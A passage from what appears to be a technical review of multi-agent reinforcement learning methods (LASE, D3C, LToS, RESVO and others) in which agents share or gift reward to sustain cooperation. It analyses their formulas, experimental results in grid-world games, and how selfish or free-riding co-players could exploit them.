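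Even without the cut-off, agents couldn't reliably penalize defectors. The share multiplies agent i's own reward, so if a partner's defection leaves agent i with a reward of −0.2, a negative share would give the defector a positive reward.

The formula also matches gifts to contributions only loosely. Dividing by M removes all information about how much j's choice mattered. In the example, agent i would still give away a quarter of its reward if cleaning had raised its expected reward by 0.06 instead of 6. The gift is also a share of what agent i earns at that step, while the benefit of cleaning comes later. If j cleans while agent i is still walking toward an apple, j receives nothing because agent i has not yet earned a reward to share.

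### Predicting a co-player by imagining its view

A LASE agent learns Q_i with a value network, which takes in the agent's own observation and everyone's actions. It also trains a policy network, which learns how to act on a given observation. Both networks learn from the agent's own game reward, excluding gifts. The agent uses this policy network to predict its co-players' moves, by working out what it would do if it saw what they see. A separate policy, trained on the reward after gifts, chooses the agent's own moves.

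It can't actually see what they see, because each agent observes only a small part of the map (5 by 5 squares in this version of Cleanup). Another network therefore converts the agent's own observation, together with j's identity, into a simulated observation ô_j. Kong and colleagues train it to minimise

(1 − δ) · (error in predicting j's action) + δ · |ô_j − o_i|

with δ = 0.1. The first term rewards simulated observations that lead to correct predictions. The second keeps the simulated observation close to the agent's own, so that features of the environment common to both views survive the conversion. Nothing in this formula compares ô_j with j's true observation, so the simulated view only has to be useful for prediction.

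As a check, Kong and colleagues gave the agents their co-players' real observations instead. In Coins, the average share given fell slightly, from 0.222 to 0.193, but its standard deviation fell from 0.186 to 0.055. Imagining the other's view seems to make the gifts vary much more, with little change in their average size.

In this design, an agent needs to see what its co-players do, and the co-players have to count its gifts as reward. The agents don't need to know each other's rewards, which a caring weight would require.

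### Gifts as a reward for surprise

In an appendix, Kong and colleagues analyse a simpler case with two players and two actions. They assume fully trained prediction networks and replace Q_i with the immediate payoff. Let θ be the rate at which an agent predicts that its partner will cooperate. If the partner cooperates, the agent gives it a share of 1 − θ. If the partner defects, the formula gives −θ, which the cut-off raises to zero. These shares don't depend on the agent's own move.

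A partner that the agent expects to cooperate 10% of the time therefore gets 90% of the agent's reward whenever it cooperates, while one expected to cooperate 95% of the time gets 5%. If the predictions are accurate, a partner that cooperates at rate θ gets an average share of θ(1 − θ) per round. This share is highest, at 25%, for a partner that cooperates half the time. It is 9% for a partner that cooperates in either 10% or 90% of rounds, and zero for one that always cooperates or always defects.

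We can use Kong and colleagues' update rule to work out what this does to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. The calculations here and below assume that predictions are accurate and that gifts count as income. (One line of the appendix leaves out a factor of T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, but the update rule includes it.) Suppose two LASE agents cooperate at rates θ₁ and θ₂. By cooperating instead of defecting, agent 1 gains

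- θ₂ + (1 − θ₁) − 1.2θ₂ if agent 2 cooperates
- −0.2 + 1.2(1 − θ₁) if agent 2 defects

In the first case, agent 1 keeps the fraction θ₂ of its payoff of 1 and receives the fraction 1 − θ₁ of its partner's payoff. If it had defected, it would have kept the fraction θ₂ of 1.2 and received nothing. In the second case, it loses 0.2 in the game but receives part of the defector's 1.2.

When both agents cooperate at the same rate θ, each of these expressions equals 1 − 1.2θ, so the agents cooperate more when θ is below 5/6 and less when it is above. They end up at 5/6 from any starting rates, equal or not. Each then earns an average of 5/6 per round, compared with 0 for two selfish learners and 1 for full cooperation. They can't sustain full cooperation because the gifts that support it shrink to zero as the agents approach it.

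A harsher dilemma lowers the rate. If mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, the temptation T is at least 1 and a lone cooperator gets S, two equally cooperative LASE agents settle at

θ = (S + T) / (S + 2T − 1)

This gives 2/3 for T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, and 1/2 for T = 2 and S = −1, the harshest values Kong and colleagues considered. It agrees with their simulations, in which LASE agents cooperated more than half the time in prisoner's dilemmas.

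The agents that Kong and colleagues trained cooperated more than the theory predicts, both doing so about 93% of the time. One reason may be that they remembered the previous round, which the analysis leaves out. They may also have underestimated each other. The calculation requires the predicted rate of cooperation to equal 5/6, so two agents that each predicted 83% could both keep cooperating at 93%. This error would be natural for LASE, because its prediction network learns from game rewards alone, which favour defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If this explanation is right, better predictions would have led to less cooperation.

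### What a partner can get out of a LASE agent

Suppose a LASE agent always cooperates but still updates its predictions and makes gifts. This could happen if its training stopped after it had learned to play with agents like itself. Its partner makes no gifts. The partner receives 1 plus a gift of 1 − θ when it cooperates, and 1.2 when it defects. The results depend on how often the partner cooperates.

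| Partner's rate of cooperation | Gift after cooperation | Partner's average reward | LASE agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (never given) | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An ordinary selfish learner that takes the LASE agent's predictions as given will settle on cooperating 80% of the time, where cooperating and defecting give it the same reward. This is a decent result for the LASE agent, since a plain cooperator would get −0.2 from such a partner. But a partner that understands how its behaviour shapes the predictions can do better by cooperating only 40% of the time, which keeps the LASE agent's expectations low and its gifts large. The partner then earns 1.36 per round, more than it could get by always defecting, and leaves the LASE agent with 0.04. A partner that always cooperates earns the least.

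To manage predictions in this way, a partner has to be unpredictable. If it strictly alternated between cooperating and defecting, a LASE agent that remembers the previous round would soon predict its moves correctly and give it nothing. The partner also has to look far enough ahead to notice that cooperating now reduces the gifts it receives later, which simple learners may not discover.

The roles reverse if the LASE agent keeps learning how to play. Since its partner gives nothing, it has no reason to cooperate. When the partner cooperates, the LASE agent keeps 1.2θ by defecting and θ by cooperating. When the partner defects, it gets 0 by defecting and −0.2 by cooperating. So it always defects, but its gifts still give the partner a reason to cooperate. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 0.2 and receives a gift of 1.2(1 − θ), so it settles at cooperating 5/6 of the time, where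 the gift just covers its loss. The LASE agent then earns 0.83 per round on average, and the partner earns about zero.

This is the same case as the lone giver in the first section, where a fixed share had to exceed 1/6 to make a selfish partner cooperate. The LASE formula leads to a gift of exactly 1/6, because the partner stops becoming more cooperative once the gift has shrunk to that size.

LASE therefore protects itself in two ways in this game. The gift rule gives nothing to a partner that always defects, and ordinary selfish learning stops the agent from cooperating with such a partner. A LASE agent that has learned to defect can't end up with less than zero, whatever its partner does. Even when the partner manages the agent's predictions, each gets 0.21 per round.

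LASE is safer than it is fair. When a selfish learner faces a LASE agent, the learner does nearly all of the cooperating and gains nothing, while the LASE agent defects in every round and takes the whole surplus. The learner would get 0.83 instead of zero if it were also a LASE agent. This gives designers a reason to adopt LASE, but it doesn't help a partner that can't give gifts or whose designer didn't think to include them.

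Much of the unfairness comes from the prediction step. Kong and colleagues also tested a stripped-down version of LASE that assumes a co-player is equally likely to take any of its actions. With two actions, this version gives away half of its reward after every act of cooperation, however reliable the partner is. The same update rule then leads to these results:

| Pair of learners | Rates of cooperation | Average rewards |
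|---|---|---|
| Two selfish | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| LASE and selfish | 0, 5/6 | 0.83, 0 |
| Two LASE | 5/6, 5/6 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Stripped-down LASE and selfish | 0, 1 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Two stripped-down LASE | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without predictions, LASE's gifts don't fade, so two such agents cooperate fully, and a selfish partner gets 40% of the total. A partner also has nothing to gain from keeping expectations low. But the agent gives away more than it needs to, as it did in the grid-world games. Kong and colleagues count the full version's smaller gifts as an advantage, because they regard gifts as communication that reduces the giver's reward. In this prisoner's dilemma, though, the predictions, which are the part of LASE that most resembles empathy, make cooperation rarer and reduce a selfish partner's reward.

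The result may not carry over to larger games. In Cleanup, an agent chooses among seven actions at each step, and even a dependable cleaner's next move is hard to predict, so a LASE agent will often only partly expect the cleaner's help. A LASE agent in Cleanup did give more to a constant cleaner than to a constant apple-picker. But if it could predict a helpful co-player much more accurately, it would give that co-player less.

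### Empathy with a fixed weight

In most other recent models of empathy, the agent cares about its partner instead of giving to it, and the caring weight doesn't depend on how the partner behaves. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, show what this leaves out. Their agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent scores each possible action by a quantity called expected free energy. In their games, this is the expected payoff with its sign reversed, minus a bonus for learning about the partner. Each agent minimises

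G = (1 − λ) · G_self + λ · G_other

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes. As it plays, the agent estimates how cooperative, reciprocal and caring its partner is.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited, two agents with λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. Two agents with λ = 0 never did, even though they had the same ability to predict each other. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 earned 0 per round while the partner earned 5. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, because λ, how much it cared about the partner, did not depend on those predictions.

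In this game, an agent with a moderate fixed weight λ treats defectors better than cooperators. Helping a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, so the agent prefers to help when λ is above 0.2. Helping a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the cooperator's by 3, so λ must be above 0.4. An agent with λ = 0.3 that considers only the current round would therefore cooperate with a defector and exploit a cooperator.

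Good predictions helped when the partner responded to the agent's behaviour. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with λ = 0.3 that considered one round at a time cooperated in 47% of rounds. When it planned two rounds ahead, it cooperated in 95% and earned more. Self-interested planning is enough to explain the change, since the agent's concern for its partner stayed the same. Albarracin and colleagues say the natural next step is to make λ depend on the partner's inferred λ, which would bring their model close to Levine's formula for human players.

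Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, likewise found that knowing about a partner's needs doesn't make an agent help. Their agents earn reward by reducing their "drive", a measure of how far their energy is from a desired level. In the simplest game, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that can't reach any. When the agent could observe the partner's energy but its objective included only its own drive, it hardly ever shared. When half of the partner's drive was added to its own, it shared often, even if it couldn't see the partner's energy. When it could see the partner's energy and also had the added drive, it shared more selectively, passing food when the partner's energy was low.

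Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy and showed only an outward "expression" of it, a list of five numbers. The agent learned to read expressions by observing how its own expression varied with its own energy, which was enough to support sharing. This worked because both agents expressed their states in the same way. The partner in this game has no moves of its own, so it can't free-ride, and the experiment doesn't test whether a fixed weight of 0.5 is safe.

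Mohamed and colleagues use the same idea to estimate rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happen to the others. In a game called Escape Room, pulling a lever that helps open a door reduces an agent's reward by 1, and each agent at the open door gets 10. Selfish learners never learned to pull the lever. Some of the agents that estimated others' rewards reached the best possible group total, because they had learned from their own exits how much reward the others would get for leaving.

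These agents recover a co-player's true reward only if both value the same things. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples in Cleanup worth twice as much to two of the five agents, the others kept estimating those agents' rewards from what apples were worth to themselves. LASE avoids this problem because each agent only needs to know what a co-player's action is worth to itself. But a LASE agent can't detect whether helping lowered the co-player's own reward. It also has to estimate the others' observations, which Mohamed and colleagues' agents receive during training. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the social weights beforehand and held them fixed.

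A fixed weight can still come with protection if the agent is able to switch it off. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent for two-player games that never sees its partner's reward. It estimates how well the partner is doing by swapping the two players' actions in its own value function:

Q_C = Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

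The agent simultaneously learns a cooperative policy from Q_C and a hostile policy from a second function, which has a minus sign in place of the plus so that the partner's losses count as gains. It chooses between the two using a running measure of cooperation, an idea Morri and colleagues adapt from the tit-for-tat agents of Lerer and Peysakhovich. A single such agent got standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting.

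LASE agents encourage cooperation by rewarding it with gifts, whereas these agents punish defection. A partner that becomes fully reliable can therefore keep the benefits of cooperating with these agents, but it loses its gifts from LASE agents. However, punishment has so far been used only with two players, where there is no doubt about whom to punish. In a group that shares a river, hostility toward one free-rider could easily hurt everyone else, while a LASE agent can withhold its gift from that free-rider alone.

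## LASE among cooperators, defectors and selfish learners

In the prisoner's dilemma, a LASE agent has one partner, and each of the partner's moves either helps or hurts it. In a group, one agent's work can benefit everyone, including agents that do nothing in return. Kong and colleagues tested LASE in four grid-world games, first in groups of only LASE agents and then, in Cleanup, with one LASE agent among other kinds of agents.

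### Four games

Two of the games are the small versions of Coins and Cleanup described in the first section. The third is a stag hunt in which four agents have 30 steps to catch prey. A hare is worth 1 to the agent that catches it. A stag takes at least two agents to catch and is worth 10, split equally among them. Each agent leaves the game after its first catch, so the best possible total is 20, reached when two pairs each catch a stag.

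In the fourth game, four agents have 50 steps to clear six snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 and takes 4 from the agent that clears it, so the highest possible total reward is 6 × (24 − 4) = 120. Each agent does better if another clears the drift, but it still gains 2 by clearing one that nobody else will. This makes the dilemma milder than in Cleanup, where cleaning earns nothing.

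Kong and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times with different random seeds. The baselines included selfish A2C agents, the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, and agents that get a bonus for influencing others' actions. In another baseline, LIO, agents also give each other rewards, but they create these rewards instead of taking them from their own. Kong and colleagues also trained agents to maximise the whole group's reward, to estimate the best achievable result.

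LASE came close to the best possible totals in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. It also escaped mutual defection in Coins and Cleanup, where the A2C and influence-seeking agents hardly improved. Only the group-reward agents outperformed LASE, and they did so in every game except the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, an agent that leaves early gets no credit for what the others catch later. Kong and colleagues think that the group-reward agents therefore put off hunting until the last few steps and often missed the chance to hunt together.

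Larger versions of two games, with eight agents on a 12 by 12 map, gave these total rewards:

| | Cleanup | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |
| Inequity-averse | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| Influence-seeking | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| LIO | 1.3 | 20.3 |
| A2C | 0.1 | 135.0 |

LASE has a clear lead only in Cleanup. The snowdrift score is hard to judge because Kong and colleagues don't give the best possible total for twelve drifts and eight agents. If clearing a drift still gives every agent a reward of 6, the best total is 528, and the LASE agents cleared fewer than half of the drifts. If the rewards were scaled down so that each drift is worth the same to the group as before, the best total is 240, and LASE nearly reached it.

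### How much the agents give away

Kong and colleagues measured the gifts at the end of training for both LASE and a version of it that doesn't predict what its co-players will do.

| Game | LASE | LASE without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 0.222 | 0.343 |
| Cleanup | 0.346 | 0.457 |
| Snowdrift | 0.234 | 0.354 |
| Stag hunt | 0.072 | 0.081 |

Gifts were smallest in the stag hunt, where they are least needed because an agent whose partner hunts stags already does best by hunting stags too.

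It isn't clear what the figures measure. The 0.346 for Cleanup can't be the average gift to one co-player, because the formula caps that at a third in a group of four. It could be the total share that each agent gives away, about 35%. But the formula in the paper's appendix adds up the gifts of all four agents, so each would give away only about 9%.

Agents that could predict their co-players gave less in all four games. Gifts in Cleanup shrank further, from 0.346 to 0.295, when Kong and colleagues gave the agents their co-players' actual observations. This fits the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, where a LASE agent gives less to a partner whose help it expects.

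Total reward was slightly lower without predictions. The larger gifts made groups more equal only in Coins, and only slightly. On the equality measure described below, groups in Cleanup scored 0.802 with predictions and 0.685 without them. Predictions therefore seem to help direct gifts to the agents that earn least. They had the opposite effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where they left a selfish partner with a smaller share of the gains.

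### One cleaner and three payers

In the Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues show in detail, one of the four LASE agents did all the cleaning and earned no reward from the game itself. The other three collected apples and gave the cleaner more of their reward than they gave each other. Kong and colleagues argue that these three weren't free-riding, because both jobs are necessary and the collectors rewarded the cleaner for its work.

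To measure fairness, they used

E = 1 − [ Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| ] ÷ [ 2N · Σ_i R_i ]

where R_i is agent i's reward and N is the number of agents. E is 1 when all agents earn the same. LASE scored 0.802 in Cleanup and the group-reward agents scored 0.496. In the group-reward run that Kong and colleagues show, two agents earned everything and the other two nothing, which gives an E of 0.5 if the two earners get equal amounts.

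We can use the same measure to estimate how much reward the cleaner received. If three agents collect equal numbers of apples and the cleaner gets nothing, E is 0.75. If each collector then gives the cleaner a share g of its reward, E becomes 1 − (1 − 4g)/4 for g up to a quarter. A score of 0.802 corresponds to a g of about 0.05, which would leave the cleaner with roughly a sixth of what each collector keeps. An equal split would take a g of 0.25. This estimate assumes that the collectors earn the same and that any gifts among them cancel out. If they earned unequal amounts, the cleaner may have received more, but the split was probably still far from equal.

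LASE didn't have the highest equality score in any of the four games, but a high equality score doesn't always mean a method works well. In Cleanup, selfish A2C agents scored 0.824 and influence-seeking agents 0.892, both above LASE, because everyone in those groups earned almost nothing. Kong and colleagues say fairness should be judged together with total reward, and on that basis LASE looks good in Cleanup. The inequity-averse agents scored 0.708 there and also earned less in total than LASE.

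Another way to treat a cleaner fairly is to take turns, as D3C agents did. Mohamed and colleagues encouraged this by recording which agents had earned more than others across episodes and discounting those agents' further gains. In Escape Room, this spread the penalty for pulling the lever more evenly but reduced the group's total reward by about a quarter. In Cleanup, none of the 24 settings they tried clearly improved the results. They explain that cleaning is continuous work, which is hard to divide into turns.

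### Three scripted co-players

To test whether LASE can tell helpful agents from unhelpful ones, Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with three agents that followed fixed rules. One always cleaned, one always went after apples, and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave the largest share of its reward to the cleaner, less to the random agent, and the least to the apple-picker.

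This is direct evidence that LASE gives less to free-riders in a group, where D3C agents would struggle to work out which co-player had caused a fall in their return. But the test is easy, because the apple-picker never cleaned and didn't learn, so it couldn't discover that a little cleaning would bring in gifts.

A learning free-rider might even pretend to clean. A LASE agent judges its co-players from their chosen actions and its own limited view of the map. In this version of Cleanup, an agent can choose "clean" anywhere, but the action removes waste only if the agent is standing on it. If a free-rider chose "clean" on dry ground, out of the LASE agent's sight, the LASE agent might mistake it for a real cleaner. The LASE agent would stop sharing reward with it only once its value network had learned that this co-player's "clean" actions didn't lead to apples. Kong and colleagues didn't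 test such a free-rider.

### One payer among selfish learners

In the second test, a LASE agent trained in Cleanup with three selfish A2C agents for 30,000 episodes. One selfish agent learned to clean in return for gifts, while the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. The group's total reward was about the same as in the first section, where an agent trained on group reward did all the cleaning without receiving gifts.

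The gifts may also have made cleaning easier to learn, because the other benefits of cleaning are delayed. If the LASE agent eats an apple while another agent cleans, the cleaner receives the gift immediately. The test works only because the A2C agents count gifts as reward, just as the lone giver's partner had to in the prisoner's dilemma.

The two A2C agents that collected apples were free-riders even by Kong and colleagues' standard, since they neither cleaned nor paid the cleaner. The LASE agent had no reason to give them anything, but they didn't need its gifts. To compare their rewards with the payers', suppose that one agent cleans, the other three each collect apples worth 1, and each payer gives the cleaner a third of its reward, the most that LASE allows.

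| Collectors that pay | Cleaner | Each payer | Each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | – |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Agents that give nothing to the cleaner always do better than those that give, and when a giver stops, the cleaner loses that reward. Smaller gifts would narrow the gap between givers and non-givers but leave the cleaner with even less. The LASE agent still benefits from giving if nobody would clean otherwise, but it would benefit more if another agent gave instead.

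Kong and colleagues write that LASE avoids exploitation because it stops giving to agents that constantly exploit it. This is true of gifts, but an agent that receives no gifts can still collect apples in Cleanup. A defector in the ten-player prisoner's dilemma loses everything the sharers have to offer, whereas a free-rider in Cleanup loses only a gift it may never have counted on. The givers can't take away its apples without giving up their own. This version of Cleanup also has no beam for fining others, so the LASE agents had no other way to put pressure on a free-rider.

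They didn't test several LASE agents together with a persistent free-rider. The formula suggests that the LASE agents would keep paying the cleaner, because each gift depends on what the cleaner does and not on whether the other collectors pay. Cooperation among them could therefore survive one free-rider. But the cleaner earns less for every collector that doesn't pay. If the cleaner is a LASE agent, it trains on its reward after gifts, so it might switch to collecting apples and wait for another agent to clean. A simple test would put three LASE agents in a group with one agent that never cleans or pays.

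### Refusing a gift

LASE agents can't turn down gifts, and Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if they could. Being able to refuse could matter in a few situations, even though a gift of apples only adds to the recipient's reward.

One case is when the giver's reward is negative. LASE shares a fraction of the agent's reward at each step, so an agent that has just lost reward can pass part of the loss to a co-player that helped it. In a three-agent version of Coins, for example, C might take A's coin, reducing A's reward by 2, while B does something useful for A. A could then pass up to half of its loss to B. This rarely happens in the four games that Kong and colleagues used. If it did, B would be better off refusing the transfer, just as D3C agents would be better off refusing a share of losses from a co-player that ignores theirs.

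A cleaner might also refuse a small gift to get a larger one, like the second player in the ultimatum game. This wouldn't work against LASE, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the co-player accepted. The cleaner would do better to clean less predictably, like the partner that kept expectations low in the prisoner's dilemma.

The option to refuse gifts could also help free-riders, even though it looks like a protection for recipients. In the test with A2C agents, any of the three might have ended up with the worst job, cleaning the river. An agent that refused all gifts would have no gifts to gain by cleaning, so the job would fall to one of the others, and the agent that refused could go on eating apples. If all three refused, the LASE agent could get the river cleaned only by doing it itself.

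### Later work

The experimental evidence on LASE still seems to come only from its designers. Mohamed and colleagues cite it as a use of perspective-taking but don't run it. Two other papers discuss LASE or share some of its authors, but neither uses it as a baseline. In the checklist published with their paper, Kong and colleagues said they were still preparing the code for release.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, object that Kong and colleagues' fairness figures for LASE count gifts as well as the reward from the game. They argue that an agent that cleans for gifts is still at a disadvantage because it never directly earns the reward that the task is about. This objection holds if gifts are only a training signal, because the cleaner then gets nothing for its work and the figures understate the inequality. But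 if gifts are real income, a cleaner is no worse off than a collector with the same total.

Kim and Sycara's own agents don't make gifts. Each agent estimates its own future reward and the group's average, and works out how to change its policy to raise each one. When the two changes conflict, the agent gives priority to the lower estimate, which is its own if it earns less than average and the group's if it earns more. It keeps only the part of that change that doesn't reduce the other estimate.

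In a four-agent Cleanup, Kim and Sycara's agents reached an equality of 0.777 when only apples were counted, compared with 0.442 for agents trained on the group's reward. By the same measure, a LASE group with a single full-time cleaner can't score above 0.75. This comparison is rough because Kim and Sycara used a different version of the game, in which two agents start near the river and two near the apples. All the agents in a group used the same method, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a free-rider in the group.

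*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) replaces gifts with fines. Fanqi Kong and Xue Feng worked on both this paper and LASE, but the paper uses D3C as a baseline rather than LASE. Each agent first learns which of a co-player's actions would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defection. It can then fine the co-player, which lowers both agents' rewards by the same amount. In Coins, the maximum fine is 1.1, slightly more than the reward of 1 that an agent gets for taking the wrong coin. If earlier fines haven't reduced a co-player's defections, the agent fines it less often.

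Groups of these agents also came close to the best totals, scoring 119.6 out of 120 in the snowdrift game and 19.0 out of 20 in the stag hunt. Tang and colleagues didn't test them in Cleanup, where LASE had its clearest advantage.

They did test single agents against a wider range of opponents than Kong and colleagues had used, in the stag hunt and in a game where players contribute to a common pool. Some opponents always cooperated, always defected or acted at random, and others were still learning. The agent rarely fined the cooperators. It fined learning opponents less as they became more cooperative, a kind of response that the scripted test of LASE couldn't measure. It fined the constant defector often at first, but less once the fines had proved useless. The agent therefore wastes less on pointless fines, but a defector that keeps ignoring them eventually faces few.

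## Agents with a second policy that decides how much to share

D3C agents find their shares by random trial, and LASE agents compute theirs from a formula. A third approach gives each agent two policies, one that plays the game and one that sets the shares. The sharing policy also learns from experience, so it needs its own goal, and the designs differ most in that goal. If the goal is the group's total reward, the policy isn't rewarded for protecting its agent from exploitation. If it is the agent's own reward, the policy may stop sharing as soon as sharing doesn't increase that reward.

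### Sharing with neighbours

Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, designed LToS ("learning to share") for networks in which agents mainly affect their neighbours, such as traffic lights at adjoining junctions. Agents mix their rewards as in D3C, but each shares only with its neighbours. A D3C agent uses the same shares in every situation until its next update, whereas an LToS agent's upper policy can choose new shares at every step based on the current situation. The lower policy then takes the shares the agent's neighbours have chosen to give it as input and picks an action.

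Yi and colleagues write the two policies as a two-level optimisation:

maximise J(π*(φ)) over φ

φ denotes the upper policies, and π*(φ) is the behaviour the lower policies converge to when φ sets the shares. J is the discounted sum of all agents' rewards. Solving this exactly would require retraining the lower policies after every change to the upper ones, so the agents alternate between updating the two.

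Budget balance means the mixed rewards have the same sum as the game rewards, so the upper policies can work toward the group's total by raising the sum of the mixed rewards. Each agent estimates how much its mixed reward would rise if an incoming share were slightly larger, and sends that estimate to the neighbour that sets the share. The neighbour then shifts its shares toward the recipients that report the largest gains. The agents don't need a central coordinator, but neighbours have to exchange observations, rewards and shares as well as these estimates.

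The first test was a prisoner's dilemma in a corridor. Two agents start on either side of a central goal, and each has another goal farther away at its own end. Reaching a goal earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. If both head for the centre, one of them gets the reward at random, so selfish agents average about 0.5. If both walk to their own ends, each earns nearly 1. LToS agents quickly learned to do this, at first with one agent giving its whole reward to the other. But the game isn't a demanding test, because both agents started with an even split of their rewards, which already removes the dilemma. Agents whose shares stayed fixed at that split also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

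In a larger game, 20 agents search for 12 food sources. Eating earns a reward of 1 and attacking another agent earns 2, but the victim loses 4. Each agent can share reward with its three nearest agents. LToS agents averaged a reward of 0.86 per step, compared with 0.71 for agents with fixed shares and 0.66 for agents using the same lower policy without sharing. The highest possible average was about 0.95.

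Fixed shares helped so little because they were too small to remove the incentive to attack. Suppose each agent gives a share w of its reward to each of its three neighbours. Attacking one of them is then worth 2(1 − 3w) − 4w = 2 − 10w to the attacker, while eating is worth 1 − 3w. Yi and colleagues started the agents at w = 1/6, which makes eating worth 0.5 and attacking worth 0.33. An agent near food would therefore eat, but one with no food in reach would still gain by attacking. The share w has to exceed 1/5 to remove that incentive.

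The third test used traffic lights at 36 junctions in a simulated city grid. With LToS, a vehicle waited for 0.58 red lights per junction on average, compared with 0.78 without sharing and 0.80 with fixed shares. The lowest possible figure was about 0.50. Most lights kept less of their reward during the two rush hours, and the least during the heavier one. LToS also did best in a test that used a map of part of Shenzhen and real traffic data.

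In all three tests, every agent used LToS, so there were no outside free-riders. The upper policy serves the group, and a free-rider's reward counts equally toward the group's total. Suppose an LToS agent, A, plays the first section's prisoner's dilemma with a selfish partner, B, which counts gifts as income. Like the lone giver in that section, A can defect and still get B to cooperate, and the total is then 1 whether A gives away 20% of its reward or 90%. If A gives away everything, it no longer loses anything by cooperating, so the total can reach 2, all of which goes to B. An upper policy that maximises the total would therefore have A cooperate and keep nothing. B could also exaggerate its reported gains to attract larger shares, since the algorithm doesn't check them.

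A similar design uses caring instead of giving. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2024) trains robots that can block each other in narrow corridors. Each robot's partner is the robot whose shortest path conflicts most with its own. Its upper policy chooses an angle Z between 0° and 45°, and its lower policy learns from cos Z times its own reward plus sin Z times its partner's. This amounts to a caring weight between 0 and 1. The upper policy learns from the sum of the two robots' rewards, so it is trained to benefit the pair, regardless of which robot gives way. All the robots used the same trained network, and a selfish robot among them could probably get the others to give way every time.

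### Sharing that sorts agents into roles

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, used shared reward to divide work between agents. In their method, RESVO, each agent has a sharing function that observes the situation and the others' actions, then sets a ratio w_ij for every agent j, including itself. Agent j learns from

w_jj · r_j + Σ_{i≠j} w_ij · r_i

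An agent's ratios don't have to add up to 1, so RESVO isn't budget balanced. Li and colleagues argue that an apple may depend on the work of several cleaners, and the agent that eats it should be able to reward them all. This makes sense for a training signal, but if the rewards were income, an agent that earned 1 and set a ratio of 0.9 for each of three agents would pay out 2.7.

The sharing function serves its own agent. The agents play some episodes, update their acting policies using the mixed rewards, and play again. Each sharing function is then adjusted to maximise

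E[ Σ_t γ^t · ( r̂_i(t) − α·‖W_i − W_i^(k)‖² ) ]

where r̂_i is the agent's own game reward after the update. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if it changes what other agents learn in a way that helps the sharer. The method looks for exactly the effect that an agent misses when it treats its co-players as fixed. Gifts also cost the sharing function nothing, because r̂_i includes neither what the agent gives nor what it receives.

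The second term is the regulariser, which limits the number of roles. W is the matrix of all the sharing ratios, and W^(k) is the closest matrix to it with rank k, meaning one built from only k independent patterns of ratios. W_i and W_i^(k) are agent i's parts of these matrices, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if two of three agents receive identical ratios from everyone, the rank of W is at most 2. Agents that receive similar ratios learn from similar rewards, so they tend to do the same job. Another training term encourages roles that can be inferred from each agent's past behaviour, which keeps roles from changing too quickly. The acting policy also takes the role as an input.

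The designer has to choose the number of roles, k. Li and colleagues used one role for the prisoner's dilemma and two for Escape Room and Cleanup. In ten-player Cleanup, RESVO worked well with two, three or four roles but much worse with one or nine.

With suitable values of k, RESVO did better than the methods Li and colleagues compared it with:

- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it reached stable cooperation. D3C and LToS agents soon cooperated too, but later lapsed. In the LToS run, the lapse came after one agent stopped sharing with the other.
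- In a three-player Escape Room, where two agents must pull a lever for the third to leave, D3C and LIO needed about four times as much training as RESVO. LToS never found the best solution.
- In two-player Cleanup, one RESVO agent cleaned while the other ate apples and shared its reward. The D3C and LToS agents hardly cleaned at all.
- In ten-player Cleanup, RESVO earned about twice as much as LIO. Adding RESVO's role terms to D3C and LToS improved both.

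The poor D3C results in Cleanup conflict with those of Gemp and colleagues, whose five agents took turns cleaning. The versions of the game differ, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, so I wouldn't conclude that D3C can't solve Cleanup.

In Escape Room, the agents that pulled the lever rewarded the one that left, although we might expect the opposite. Pulling the lever earns −1, but the implementation allowed sharing ratios from −2 to 2, so an agent could multiply its −1 by −2 and give another agent a reward of 2. Budget balance would rule out this reward, because nobody earned it.

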